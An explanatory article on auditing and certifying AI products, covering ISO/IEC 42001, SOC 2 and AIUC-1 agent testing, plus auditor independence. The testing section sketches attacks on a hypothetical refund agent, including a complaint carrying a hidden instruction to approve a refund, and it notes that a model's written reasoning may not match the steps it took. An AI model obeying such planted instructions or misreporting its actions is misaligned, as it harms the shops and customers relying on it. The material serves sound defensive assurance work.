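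A surveillance audit is usually smaller than the initial audit. The auditors look at earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits and changes, and at a selection of everything else. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a certificate covering four of its AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later, AWS reported that it had completed its first surveillance audit with no findings. This is a good result for the parts the auditors examined, but a customer can't tell how much they examined.

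An AI product can change a lot in the year between audits. Tillworth has to tell its certifier promptly about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include changes of ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system, but not a new language model. If Tillworth replaced its model in May, the auditors might first hear of it the following April, when they could check whether Tillworth had followed its own procedure.

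The certifier can also audit at short notice after a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if Tillworth seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the auditors in. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months, after which the certifier restores the certificate, narrows its scope or withdraws it.

In the third year the auditors examine the whole system again. If they haven't finished by the expiry date, or Tillworth still has a major nonconformity, the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore the certificate if it completes the remaining work within six months. After that, Tillworth needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

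### Who checks the certifier

A company doesn't need ISO's permission to issue certificates against an ISO standard, so accreditation bodies assess certifiers to give buyers a reason to believe they are competent. A certifier applying to NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, has to show where its procedures address each rule on a checklist, and NABCB's assessors mark whether they agree. Certifiers must also arrange for their clients to accept observers at an audit, including assessors from the accreditation body.

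AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, gives an example of the full chain of certification and accreditation. Schellman certified AWS, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, accredited Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and AWS expects every country with a member there to recognise the certificate. The certificate doesn't cover AWS's customers, so if Tillworth runs its assistant on Bedrock, it still has to earn its own, although AWS suggests the process may be easier.

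ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 because auditing AI requires knowledge that the general rules don't cover. Each auditor now needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. Together, the audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier may not outsource the audit or advise its AI clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

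Experienced AI auditors are evidently scarce. A lead auditor normally has to take part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits and train under someone who has conducted at least three. Until as late as the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead, so a lead auditor may have trained entirely on information security.

The earliest certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS received its certificate in 2024, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced one in January 2025, also from Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). A customer could fairly ask either company whether its later audits followed the standard.

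### Security and privacy standards

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the detail on security and privacy to two older standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for the management of personal data. According to Standards Australia's guide *Spotlight on*, the AI standard comes with guidance on using all three together.

Tillworth's chat logs would matter to all three audits, but each audit covers different questions, so a company can do well on any one and badly on the others. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would ask how Tillworth decides who can read the logs and how it would notice an intruder. An ISO/IEC 27701 auditor would ask what personal data the logs contain, why Tillworth holds it, and when it deletes it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether Tillworth had considered how a fraud model trained on the logs might treat the customers who wrote them.

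The large AI developers hold different sets of certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026, updated in July) lists six of the company's eight enterprise products as in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701. The other two, ChatGPT Business and the agent platform Presence, are in scope for two of the three. The table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI holds that certificate. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products and covers its consumer plans on a separate page. Neither list reliably shows which certificates apply to the consumer versions of the companies' chatbots.

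### Reading one certificate

Automation Anywhere sells business process automation software, some of which uses AI agents. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the company has an unusually detailed scope statement.

The scope covers all the AI-based automation products that Automation Anywhere delivers to customers. It lists features that rely on written prompts, the company's own models, AI agents, and outside language models that the company accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It also lists the departments involved, from engineering to legal, and one site, the San Jose headquarters. The company is certified as both a provider and a user of AI.

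Several things appear to fall outside the certificate's scope. The scope describes products hosted in cloud accounts that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies. It covers how Automation Anywhere selects and uses outside language models, but not how their developers trained them. The certificate also doesn't list any other office where engineers might build part of a product.

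The scope statement describes products, places and people, but no risks. A customer worried that an agent might delete the wrong records can't tell from the certificate whether Automation Anywhere considered that risk. The risk assessment should show this, and the controls should be in version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, which the company finished in June 2025, four months before A-LIGN's decision.

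A certificate under the same standard can cover something very different. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026) covers ANS, a British cloud services company, as a user of Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio. The scope also includes hosting, support, and training customers to use AI. The certificate concerns how ANS manages its use of another company's AI, though a customer who saw only the words "ISO 42001 certified" might assume that LRQA had looked at how ANS builds AI models.

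A certificate's scope is sometimes missing from the first place a buyer would look. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in the industry group's public register, lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but gives no scope statement. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its own trust site.

### A certificate beside a SOC 2 report

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
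|---|---|---|
| What the reader sees | A page or two with the scope, sites and dates | A long report with the system description, controls, tests and results |
| Period | Valid for three years, with yearly surveillance | A past period, commonly six or twelve months |
| How failures appear | In an audit report that goes to the company; the certificate doesn't list them | As deviations beside each test, and in the opinion if they are serious enough |
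| Who may issue it | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | A CPA |

A company that fails an ISO audit gets no certificate, whereas one that does badly in a SOC 2 examination still gets a report. Having a certificate is therefore better evidence that a company did well than having a SOC 2 report. But the SOC 2 report contains more detail than the certificate. A customer might read in it, for example, that one former employee's account stayed open for nine days. The ISO auditors may have found the same thing, but their report belongs to the certifier and is confidential, so the customer would have to ask the company for a copy.

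Certificates are easier to obtain. OpenAI put its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on a public web page, and the same site lists a statement of applicability. A PDF on a vendor's website looks the same after the certificate is suspended, so it is worth asking the certifier whether the certificate is still valid. The certifier has to answer except in unusual cases.

The dates on a valid certificate can mislead, because the auditors may have last visited eleven months ago. Unlike the auditors behind a Type 2 report, they also weren't testing whether each control had worked all year.

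Outsiders who rely on a certificate may also have little recourse if it is wrong. On its certificate for ANS, LRQA disclaims responsibility for losses from relying on it to anyone who hasn't signed a contract with LRQA, which includes most of the people the certificate is meant to reassure.

### Good management and bad models

The obvious objection is that a company can manage its AI by the book and still sell a bad product.

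Suppose Tillworth's impact assessment shows that the fraud model flags honest customers who write in Spanish twice as often as those who write in English. Tillworth records this, assigns an employee to review the flagged requests, and has a director accept the remaining risk. Tillworth could well meet the standard even though Spanish-speaking customers would still wait longer for their money.

Oracle, which has pursued certification for its own cloud business, argues that companies need a management system precisely because nobody can guarantee an AI system's outputs in advance. The argument has some merit, since a habit of testing every new version outlasts any one set of test results. But it only supports the view that good management is necessary, and a buyer wants to know whether it is enough.

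ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the company achieved its AI objectives. If Tillworth's objective is to keep wrong flags below 2% for speakers of every language, the auditors have to ask for the figures, and a model that wrongly flags 4% of Spanish speakers becomes a problem in the audit. How much this helps depends on the objective, which Tillworth sets itself, just as it sets the commitments in a SOC 2 report. It could choose one that is much easier to achieve, such as "review the fraud model every quarter."

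ISO and the certifiers don't present the certificate as proof about a product. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A-LIGN also warns readers not to infer that any of Automation Anywhere's products are certified. ISO allows a product certification scheme to reuse the certificate, but such a scheme would have its own requirements for the product.

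Companies' announcements can blur the difference between auditing a management framework and testing an AI system. Anthropic wrote that its certificate gives independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for managing AI risks, and it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements. This means that Schellman audited a framework that includes testing, but a hurried reader could think Schellman had tested Claude itself.

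No one yet knows whether certified companies make better AI systems than similar companies without certificates. The standard is new, and companies that choose to be audited were probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison wouldn't settle the question.

### The certificate and the EU AI Act

In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing the text, and its members had until September to adopt it nationally. This approval does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

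European standards written to give a presumption of conformity with a law normally have an annex that matches their clauses to that law. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has only the four annexes of the original, none of which does this. As of late 2026, the certificate is therefore best treated as useful preparation for the EU AI Act, but it gives no presumption of conformity. DQS, a certifier that would benefit commercially from claiming more, also writes that the standard doesn't by itself confer compliance.

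ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI to meet objectives that it largely sets itself, while the EU AI Act imposes requirements on particular AI systems to protect people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. Auditors give only limited attention even to the legal obligations that a company includes in its management system, because under the certifiers' rules a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

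### How many certificates exist

There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for such figures, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of it, covers 16 standards and doesn't include the AI standard. The survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001.

Even the figures for established standards can mislead. The survey's total for ISO 9001 rose by 76% in a year, from 837,978 in 2023. Changes in which certifiers reported their data are a more likely explanation than real growth in certification. A first count for the AI standard could have the same problem.

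The number of accredited certifiers is just as unclear, because each national accreditation body keeps its own list. BSI, the British standards body, calls this a new certification market. NABCB's checklist for AI certifiers dates only from April 2026. In Ireland, the certifier Amtivo says on *ISO 42001*, an undated page for prospective clients, that it can't yet offer accredited certification to the standard, and it invites companies to register their interest.

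## Schemes that add technical tests of the AI system

Tillworth could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report even if no auditor had ever sent its assistant a message. Some newer schemes require an outsider to test the AI system itself. In October 2026, the AICPA announced one of them, a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

AIUC is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. An agent is AI software that takes actions towards a goal with some independence, such as an assistant that issues refunds. AIUC's joint product with the AICPA combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard for agents. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive"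 is a strong claim for a product still in its pilot phase. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, EisnerAmper, an accounting and advisory firm, said its partners had helped develop the certification.

### How far the CPA's opinion reaches

The product name in the announcement, "SOC 2 + AIUC-1", could describe two arrangements. If it is a SOC 2+ examination, the CPA would use the AIUC-1 requirements as extra criteria and give an opinion on whether Tillworth met them. Otherwise, there would be two separate results. The CPA's opinion would cover only the SOC 2 controls, and AIUC's certificate would cover the agent.

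AIUC-1 on its own follows the second pattern. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an auditor accredited by AIUC collects evidence about the controls and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

The auditor may well be an accounting firm, like Schellman, the first to be accredited. But a CPA firm's name on an AIUC-1 report doesn't make the work an examination under the attestation standards. A company that receives one of the first joint reports should check which criteria are named in the opinion paragraph.

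| Part | Who does it | How often | What a buyer can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 examination | A CPA | Commonly covers six or twelve months | A report with the CPA's opinion, the tests of controls and their results |
| AIUC-1 audit of controls | An auditor accredited by AIUC | Yearly | The audit report |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | AIUC | At least every three months | Evidence from the latest round |
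| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | Valid for 12 months | The certificate and its scope |

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The consultancy CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists 49 requirements in the same areas. The number may depend on the date, because Sensiba, the firm that sells accuracy reports, says AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

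The requirements are much more specific than the SOC 2 criteria, which let a company choose its own controls. Tillworth would have to tell shops how it uses their data to train models, and stop one shop's data from reaching another's customers. It would need to filter user input in real time, tell customers they are talking to AI, and keep logs for investigating incidents. It would also need a written plan, with a named owner, for responding if the assistant invents a fact and a customer loses a substantial amount of money. The society requirements concern uses such as cyberattacks, and Tillworth could probably meet them in an afternoon.

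Most of the 49 are about controls and documents. Only five require third parties to test the AI at least every three months. They cover:

- harmful replies, which include angry, deceptive or biased ones and high-risk advice
- replies outside the agent's purpose, such as a shop assistant giving medical advice
- other high-risk replies that the company has identified in its own list of risks
- hallucinations, meaning statements that the model has made up
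- tool calls, meaning the agent's instructions to other software, such as a request to pay a refund

The third item depends on how honestly Tillworth writes its list of risks. If Tillworth leaves out "promises a refund the shop's rules don't allow", the testers would have to catch that problem under one of the other headings.

To determine which requirements apply, the company and its auditor complete a questionnaire about what the agent can do and how the company built it. An internal tool with little access to data has fewer requirements to meet than an agent that talks to customers. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks.

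A scheme can require tests without requiring an outsider to run them. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, requires organisations to assess the security of their AI systems before deploying new models, before deploying new or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The organisation runs these assessments itself, and an outside assessor could confirm that they took place without having to attack the system. Testing of this kind is still better than an untested policy, but Tillworth would decide how hard to attack its own product.

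### Testing a refund agent

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* is a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about how banks and other financial institutions should adopt AI. It explains AIUC's method with a hypothetical case very close to Tillworth, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool.

AIUC starts with the control objective that the agent can use only approved tools, within the limits set for its identity and task. The assessor looks for evidence that the company has put this into practice. For Tillworth, that would include the settings that control which tools the assistant can use, the limits on how much and how often it can pay, and the records of its past tool calls. AIUC treats human approval as a supplemental control that a company may select, so Tillworth could presumably be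 certified without its rule that a person must approve refunds above $200.

A good SOC 2 auditor might do much the same work up to this point. The work differs at the next step, when an independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.

The tester might pose as a customer who is owed $300 and ask for two payments of $150, ask for the money on a different card, quote another customer's order number, or submit a complaint with a hidden instruction to approve the refund. An auditor reading Tillworth's approval policy might never think of the split payment, but a tester who tries it finds out within a minute whether the software adds the payments together.

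The result also depends on whether the tester examines the model alone or the full service. Suppose the language model agrees to the bad request in 8 of 400 attempts, but the refund code blocks all eight payments. A test of the model alone would record eight failures, while a test of the full service would record no money lost. The tester should still report the eight, since the customer may have received a written promise of a refund. A model that refuses every bad request in a laboratory could still cause losses if its payment tool at Tillworth has no limit. AIUC argues that an assessment of only the underlying model can't establish whether the company adequately controls the product it built with that model. Davis and colleagues made a similar argument.

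AIUC recommends using records of an agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals to find out what it did. It advises against relying on the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. If Tillworth's assistant writes "I checked the returns policy", an auditor should check the records for the request that fetched the policy.

Under AIUC's proposal, the report would record what result counted as acceptable, what the tester found, what the company fixed, and whether the fix worked when retested. The institution using the agent would decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A shop buying from Tillworth would benefit from all of this information, particularly the standard for passing, since "passed" could mean no successful attacks or fewer than ten.

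### One certified product

KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, one of its own AI products. According to the news site CFO Dive, the product went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered hallucinations, conversations about high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI reads. KPMG reported no critical or major vulnerabilities.

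The certificate applies to a named product, so it is not evidence about other AI that KPMG uses. KPMG wrote that it had the system independently tested and certified before endorsing it. That is more than a SOC 2 report requires, and a buyer would want to know it.

The published result of "no critical or major vulnerabilities" allows for any number of minor ones, and its meaning depends on who ranks the severity and how. For an accounting product, an invented figure in a document could be minor or disastrous depending on who relies on it. The total of 900 also combines several kinds of test. If 700 were about offensive content and only 20 about invented figures, an accountant would have learned little about the risk that mattered most.

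KPMG lists the AI companies Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the others with certified products. Audit and finance software seems to be a natural market, perhaps because its customers are used to asking for evidence. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced its certification in May. It already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* argues that a vendor's SOC 2 report doesn't cover how an agent reacts to a malicious prompt, a malformed document or a request outside its scope. Fieldguide is advertising its own certificate, but the argument is right for most SOC 2 reports. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes finance software, announced its certification on November 18.

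Buyers may also be able to find certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, through a collaboration with AIUC. An entry is only a starting point because it may not state the certificate's scope.

### What the vendor puts in scope

The standard contains no definition of an AI agent, as Zeltser points out. Vendors can therefore judge for themselves whether a product is an agent, and pick the one they want certified. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and deployments to include.

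Tillworth could use that discretion to certify the chat assistant and leave out the fraud model on the grounds that it only produces a score, even though that score determines whose refund is delayed by a week. The ISO rules for certifiers allow less discretion over such exclusions.

AIUC defines scope more broadly when it advises banks. It wants the Financial Stability Board to distinguish an agent from an "agentic system", which includes the data, tools, permissions, human oversight and other agents around the agent. Tillworth would have trouble justifying the omission under that definition. A shop can apply the same idea by asking Tillworth to diagram everything that happens between a customer's message and a payment, and to mark which parts the testers could reach.

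### What happens between tests

Quarterly testing can catch changes sooner than an annual audit. If Tillworth's supplier replaces the language model in April, AIUC's next round of tests should catch any serious change by July. The certificate lapses if the tests stop.

If the model behind an assistant changes the day after a quarterly test, the assistant could handle thousands of chats a week for almost three months before an outsider tests the new version. AIUC-1 partly addresses this gap by requiring the company to define which changes need formal approval and to test those changes itself before release.

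In its advice on banks, AIUC proposes a stricter rule of reassessing a system after any material change, including a new model version, edited instructions, new tools or permissions, and a different customer population. The reassessment could cover only the affected parts. If Tillworth gave the assistant power to change delivery addresses, for example, a tester could check that new tool without repeating every test for offensive language. I think this is a better rule than a fixed calendar for companies that change their products every week, though someone would have to pay for the extra tests.

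A buyer should also ask for the results of the latest round of testing because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It would help to have the record that AIUC itself recommended to the Financial Stability Board, which covers the tested configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and any findings still open. The version matters because the standard changes every quarter, so two vendors certified in the same year may have met different requirements.

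### Attacks and everyday mistakes

The tests behind AIUC-1 involve thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to Fieldguide. Such tests are a good way to look for dangerous failures, which may be too rare to appear in a random sample of chats, but they are a poor measure of how often the assistant is wrong in ordinary use.

Testers choose scenarios they expect to cause trouble, so the assistant's failure rate on them doesn't estimate its error rate with customers, and the formula for a clean random sample doesn't apply. Suppose Tillworth's assistant resists every attack but misstates the deadline for returning gifts in one chat out of ten. If none of the scenarios involves a gift, the assistant could pass without anyone noticing the error. AIUC-1's hallucination tests could include a random sample of real chats, but the requirement, as CompliancePoint describes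 it, doesn't specify how testers should choose their questions.

Bias is also hard to find this way, because each reply to a Spanish-speaking customer may look reasonable even if Tillworth delays those customers' refunds twice as often. A tester can detect the difference only by sending matched requests in both languages and comparing the results. AIUC-1, unlike SOC 2, lists bias among harmful outputs, but a shop that cares about bias should ask whether the testers made this comparison.

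Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the evidence behind the safety and society areas, where some controls involve judgment and documents alone may be enough to meet a requirement. A certificate that "includes technical testing" may therefore contain several findings based on documents rather than tests.

These tests do not replace a SOC 2 examination. A hundred failed attempts to extract another shop's data would not reveal that the former employee's account is still open. And if the tester finds nothing wrong in June, Tillworth's customers still need the examination to show whether the company kept its approval rule switched on in May.

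### A framework from researchers

AIUC-1 isn't the only attempt to combine the two kinds of work. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, note that research on auditing companies' procedures and research on auditing the technology are both flourishing, with little dialogue between them. They set five requirements for an assurance framework. It should:

- cover both the process of building a system and the outcomes
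- follow the system from the first proposal to monitoring after release, and include everyone involved
- give assessors clear instructions
- recommend concrete improvements
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective

The framework has four parts. An assessor would begin with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, then use a set of interview questions for each group. At Tillworth, these groups would include the managers and engineers, the shops, and the customers whose refunds are at stake. The third part is a maturity matrix, which describes good practice at every stage. The assessor uses it to rate both the process and its results. The fourth is a template for the report, including recommendations.

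Those recommendations would be useful to Tillworth, but they are also the framework's biggest difference from the other schemes. ISO auditors may not propose solutions. An assessor who recommends a new fraud filter and returns to Tillworth a year later has some incentive to conclude that the filter works.

The researchers tried the framework on a tool that a large private company uses to tag business documents for later processing, and on a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, can be used in different organisations, and finds problems specific to each system. They also concluded that assessors need flexibility in how they work and that the timing of an assessment matters.

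Two systems and six interviews are a very small test, as the researchers acknowledge in calling for larger studies over longer periods. A bigger problem is that the people who designed the framework also applied it. They knew what every question was for, so an accountant using the same documents for the first time might miss things they found. The six outsiders could judge whether the framework looked usable and effective, which is a weaker test than using it.

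Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as whether using the approach causes results such as diagnosing a problem. The pilots don't establish that, because they didn't compare the approach with another method. The researchers concede that a one-off audit might have found similar issues, but argue that a standard method also makes assessments comparable. Two teams could test that claim by separately assessing the same ten systems and seeing how often they agreed. Comparable results are a large part of what buyers hope to get from assurance, so this seems to me the most useful experiment to run next.

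The framework also doesn't establish that a good process leads to a good system. It takes this as a widely accepted premise and examines both the process and the system, on the grounds that each gives an incomplete picture. That is sensible without evidence for the premise, but it means a high rating for Tillworth's process shouldn't make up for bad test results.

### Singapore's pilot

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers wanted to learn how to test finished applications, not to certify them.

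One lesson was that the risks worth testing depend heavily on what the application does, so a standard set of questions is of limited use. Another was that suitable test data rarely exists in advance. For Tillworth's assistant, someone would have to write several hundred realistic complaints with agreed answers, including some where the shop's policy is unclear. This could easily take longer than running the tests.

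The organisers also found that checking only the final answer may not be enough. If Tillworth's assistant gives the wrong return period, the tester needs to know whether the software fetched another shop's policy or the model misread the right one, because the repairs are different. Tillworth therefore has to give the tester access to the intermediate steps, which an outsider using the chat window can't see.

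Testers often used language models to grade the answers, and the organisers advised doing this skilfully and cautiously, with human checks. Organisations joined the pilot voluntarily, so a tester hired to examine a reluctant vendor would probably get less help.

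## Auditors' independence, competence and quality

A tester who depends on a vendor for access usually depends on it for payment too. Tillworth would choose the firm that examines its refund approvals, pay the fee, and decide the next year whether to rehire it, with no say from the shops that rely on the report. If the firm gives a qualified opinion, Tillworth can look for a more lenient firm.

The conflict gets worse if the firm also sells Tillworth other services. Suppose the examination costs $40,000 and Tillworth pays the same firm $200,000 a year for tax and consulting work. The firm could then lose $240,000 by giving a harsh opinion. If the consultants designed the approval step, the auditors would also be judging their colleagues' work, which accountants call a self-review threat.

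In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use "third party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, such as government-appointed auditors. By their definition, most SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates are second-party work, although they admit that the line is often unclear in practice.

### Rules for accountants and certifiers

The accounting profession lets clients pay their auditors, but tries to limit the resulting harm by restricting auditors' other ties to those clients and having outsiders inspect the auditors' work.

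CPAs have to be independent in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means that nothing sways the auditor's judgment. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect otherwise. A partner whose husband owned part of the audited company might judge it fairly but would still not appear independent. Where the AICPA's code has no specific rule, the auditor has to identify the threats to independence, decide which are significant, and find safeguards against those. If no safeguard works, the auditor has to turn the job down.

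Licensing helps enforce these rules. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that state law reserves SOC engagements for licensed CPAs. New York law defines "attest" as a group of services that all require independence (New York State Education Department, 2026). A CPA who breaks the rules can lose the licence and the right to do any of this work.

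CPA firms also need a system for managing the quality of their work. The AICPA told the White House that an independent reviewer examines this system and a selection of the firm's engagements every three years. This is called peer review because the reviewer is normally another CPA.

Accredited certifiers answer to an accreditation body and may not advise the AI clients they certify. But a company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier.

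None of these rules automatically binds an AI testing firm that has neither a licence nor an accreditation.

| Safeguard | CPA firm | Accredited certifier | Unlicensed AI testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence rules | The profession's code and state law | The ISO rules for certifiers | Only what it agrees to |
| Who can stop it from working | State board of accountancy | Accreditation body, by withdrawing accreditation | Nobody in particular |
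| Who inspects its work | A peer reviewer, every three years | The accreditation body | Nobody, unless it joins a scheme |

Such a firm could test Tillworth's assistant, sell Tillworth a filter, and publish an "independent assessment" of that filter, all in the same week. Fraud law and its contract with Tillworth would still apply, but neither does much to help a shop judge whether the tests were any good. The firm can choose stricter duties, for example by working under ISAE 3000 and its accompanying ethics and quality rules. If it works as a CPA's specialist, the CPA has to evaluate its work.

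### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 plants, according to J-PAL's summary, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

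The researchers divided the plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Plants in the other group were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent teams repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

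Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because high emissions had become hard to hide. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state's pollution regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

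An AI vendor has the same power over its auditor as those plants had over theirs, so the result is a good reason to worry about AI audits. It is weaker evidence of how often AI auditors slant their findings. Applying the 59% figure to SOC 2 audits would be a mistake, because a CPA firm that slants its findings could lose its licence and hundreds of other clients.

Concerns about auditors' independence carry over to AI more easily than the remedy of having someone repeat the auditor's work. A second inspector can climb the same chimney a week later and take another reading. A second auditor can likewise regrade 300 of Tillworth's chats, or repeat an attack on the assistant if Tillworth has kept the version first tested. But if the second auditor disagrees about whether Tillworth's risk assessment was adequate, that doesn't show that the first was dishonest. This seems to favour technical tests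 and narrow, countable assertions, at least where the auditor's independence is in doubt.

Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors and a rule that companies can't escape. The Gujarat plants were required to have an audit, but Tillworth isn't, so it could go without one if it disliked the auditor it drew. Local politics also helped the Gujarat reform. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, lists court supervision of pollution control, active citizens, and broad agreement, even among the auditors, that the old system had failed. AI vendors and their auditors have not reached a similar agreement about AI auditing.

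Because the experiment made all the changes at once, it can't show which of them had the most effect, and copying only the cheapest one may not produce the same results.

A large buyer could adopt this whole arrangement without waiting for a law. For example, an online marketplace with 200 AI vendors could charge each a fixed fee, assign each an auditor from an approved list, and pay a second team to recheck one audit in ten. Vendors would have to accept their assigned auditor to stay on the marketplace.

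### Cheap SOC 2 reports

In the market for SOC 2 reports, a software vendor often stands between the auditor and the client. Dozens of vendors sell software that connects to a company's systems and collects evidence for the examination. The accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) like the software, which saves clients from sending in dozens of screenshots, but they object when vendors also sell a finished report within weeks, or even hours, at a low price, as some do.

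Most of these vendors aren't CPA firms and can't issue the report, so they refer clients to firms that can. Some have built networks of audit firms, often small ones, and hint in their marketing at thousands of reports a year. If ten examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and together sign 2,000 reports, they have only nine hours per report for planning, sampling, testing, writing and review.

Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other accountants in the article work for competitors of these firms, and none of them estimated how many reports are bad. Pawlicki believes that most companies hire credible firms. The vendors argue, correctly, that they have made SOC 2 cheaper and easier to get, which has some value for a company of Tillworth's size.

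In April 2026 the AICPA's ethics staff described the arrangements that worry them. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) gives these examples:

- The vendor sells a package that includes the examination, and sets the auditor's fee.
- The auditor gets a large share of its clients from one vendor.
- The vendor imposes a deadline, whatever the auditor finds.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
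- The contract forbids the auditor to disparage the vendor, which could stop the auditor from telling the client that the software missed something.
- The vendor advertises a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate".

CPAs are responsible for advertising that others do on their behalf, so the auditor can't blame the vendor for it. In some engagements the vendor is also a responsible party, so the auditor must be independent of both the vendor and the client. A more basic problem, which Grant Thornton reports from an earlier AICPA alert, is that some vendors' websites list auditors that don't appear to be licensed CPA firms.

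In the past, peer review could easily miss a templated report, because a single file may contain a competent description, sensible tests and no exceptions. Reviewers can spot the template only by comparing files, for example when a payroll company with 3,000 staff has the same risk assessment and sample sizes as a chatbot start-up with 12. In May 2026 the AICPA therefore told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, the Journal of Accountancy reports. If the timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. A firm that fails the comparison may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its finished work.

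A new CPA firm can sell reports before its first peer review. *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a blog post from Lema AI, a vendor in this market, points out that the gap hardly matters when the people at the firm are serious, but that those who aren't can take advantage of it.

Another proposed change may have the opposite effect. AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would send complaints about work that peer review covers to the firm's current or next peer review instead of to the AICPA's ethics investigators. The AICPA expects this to correct problems faster and more effectively, which is plausible for honest mistakes. But correction seems the wrong aim for a firm that signs reports without doing the work, and the next scheduled review could be a long way off.

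### The allegations against Delve

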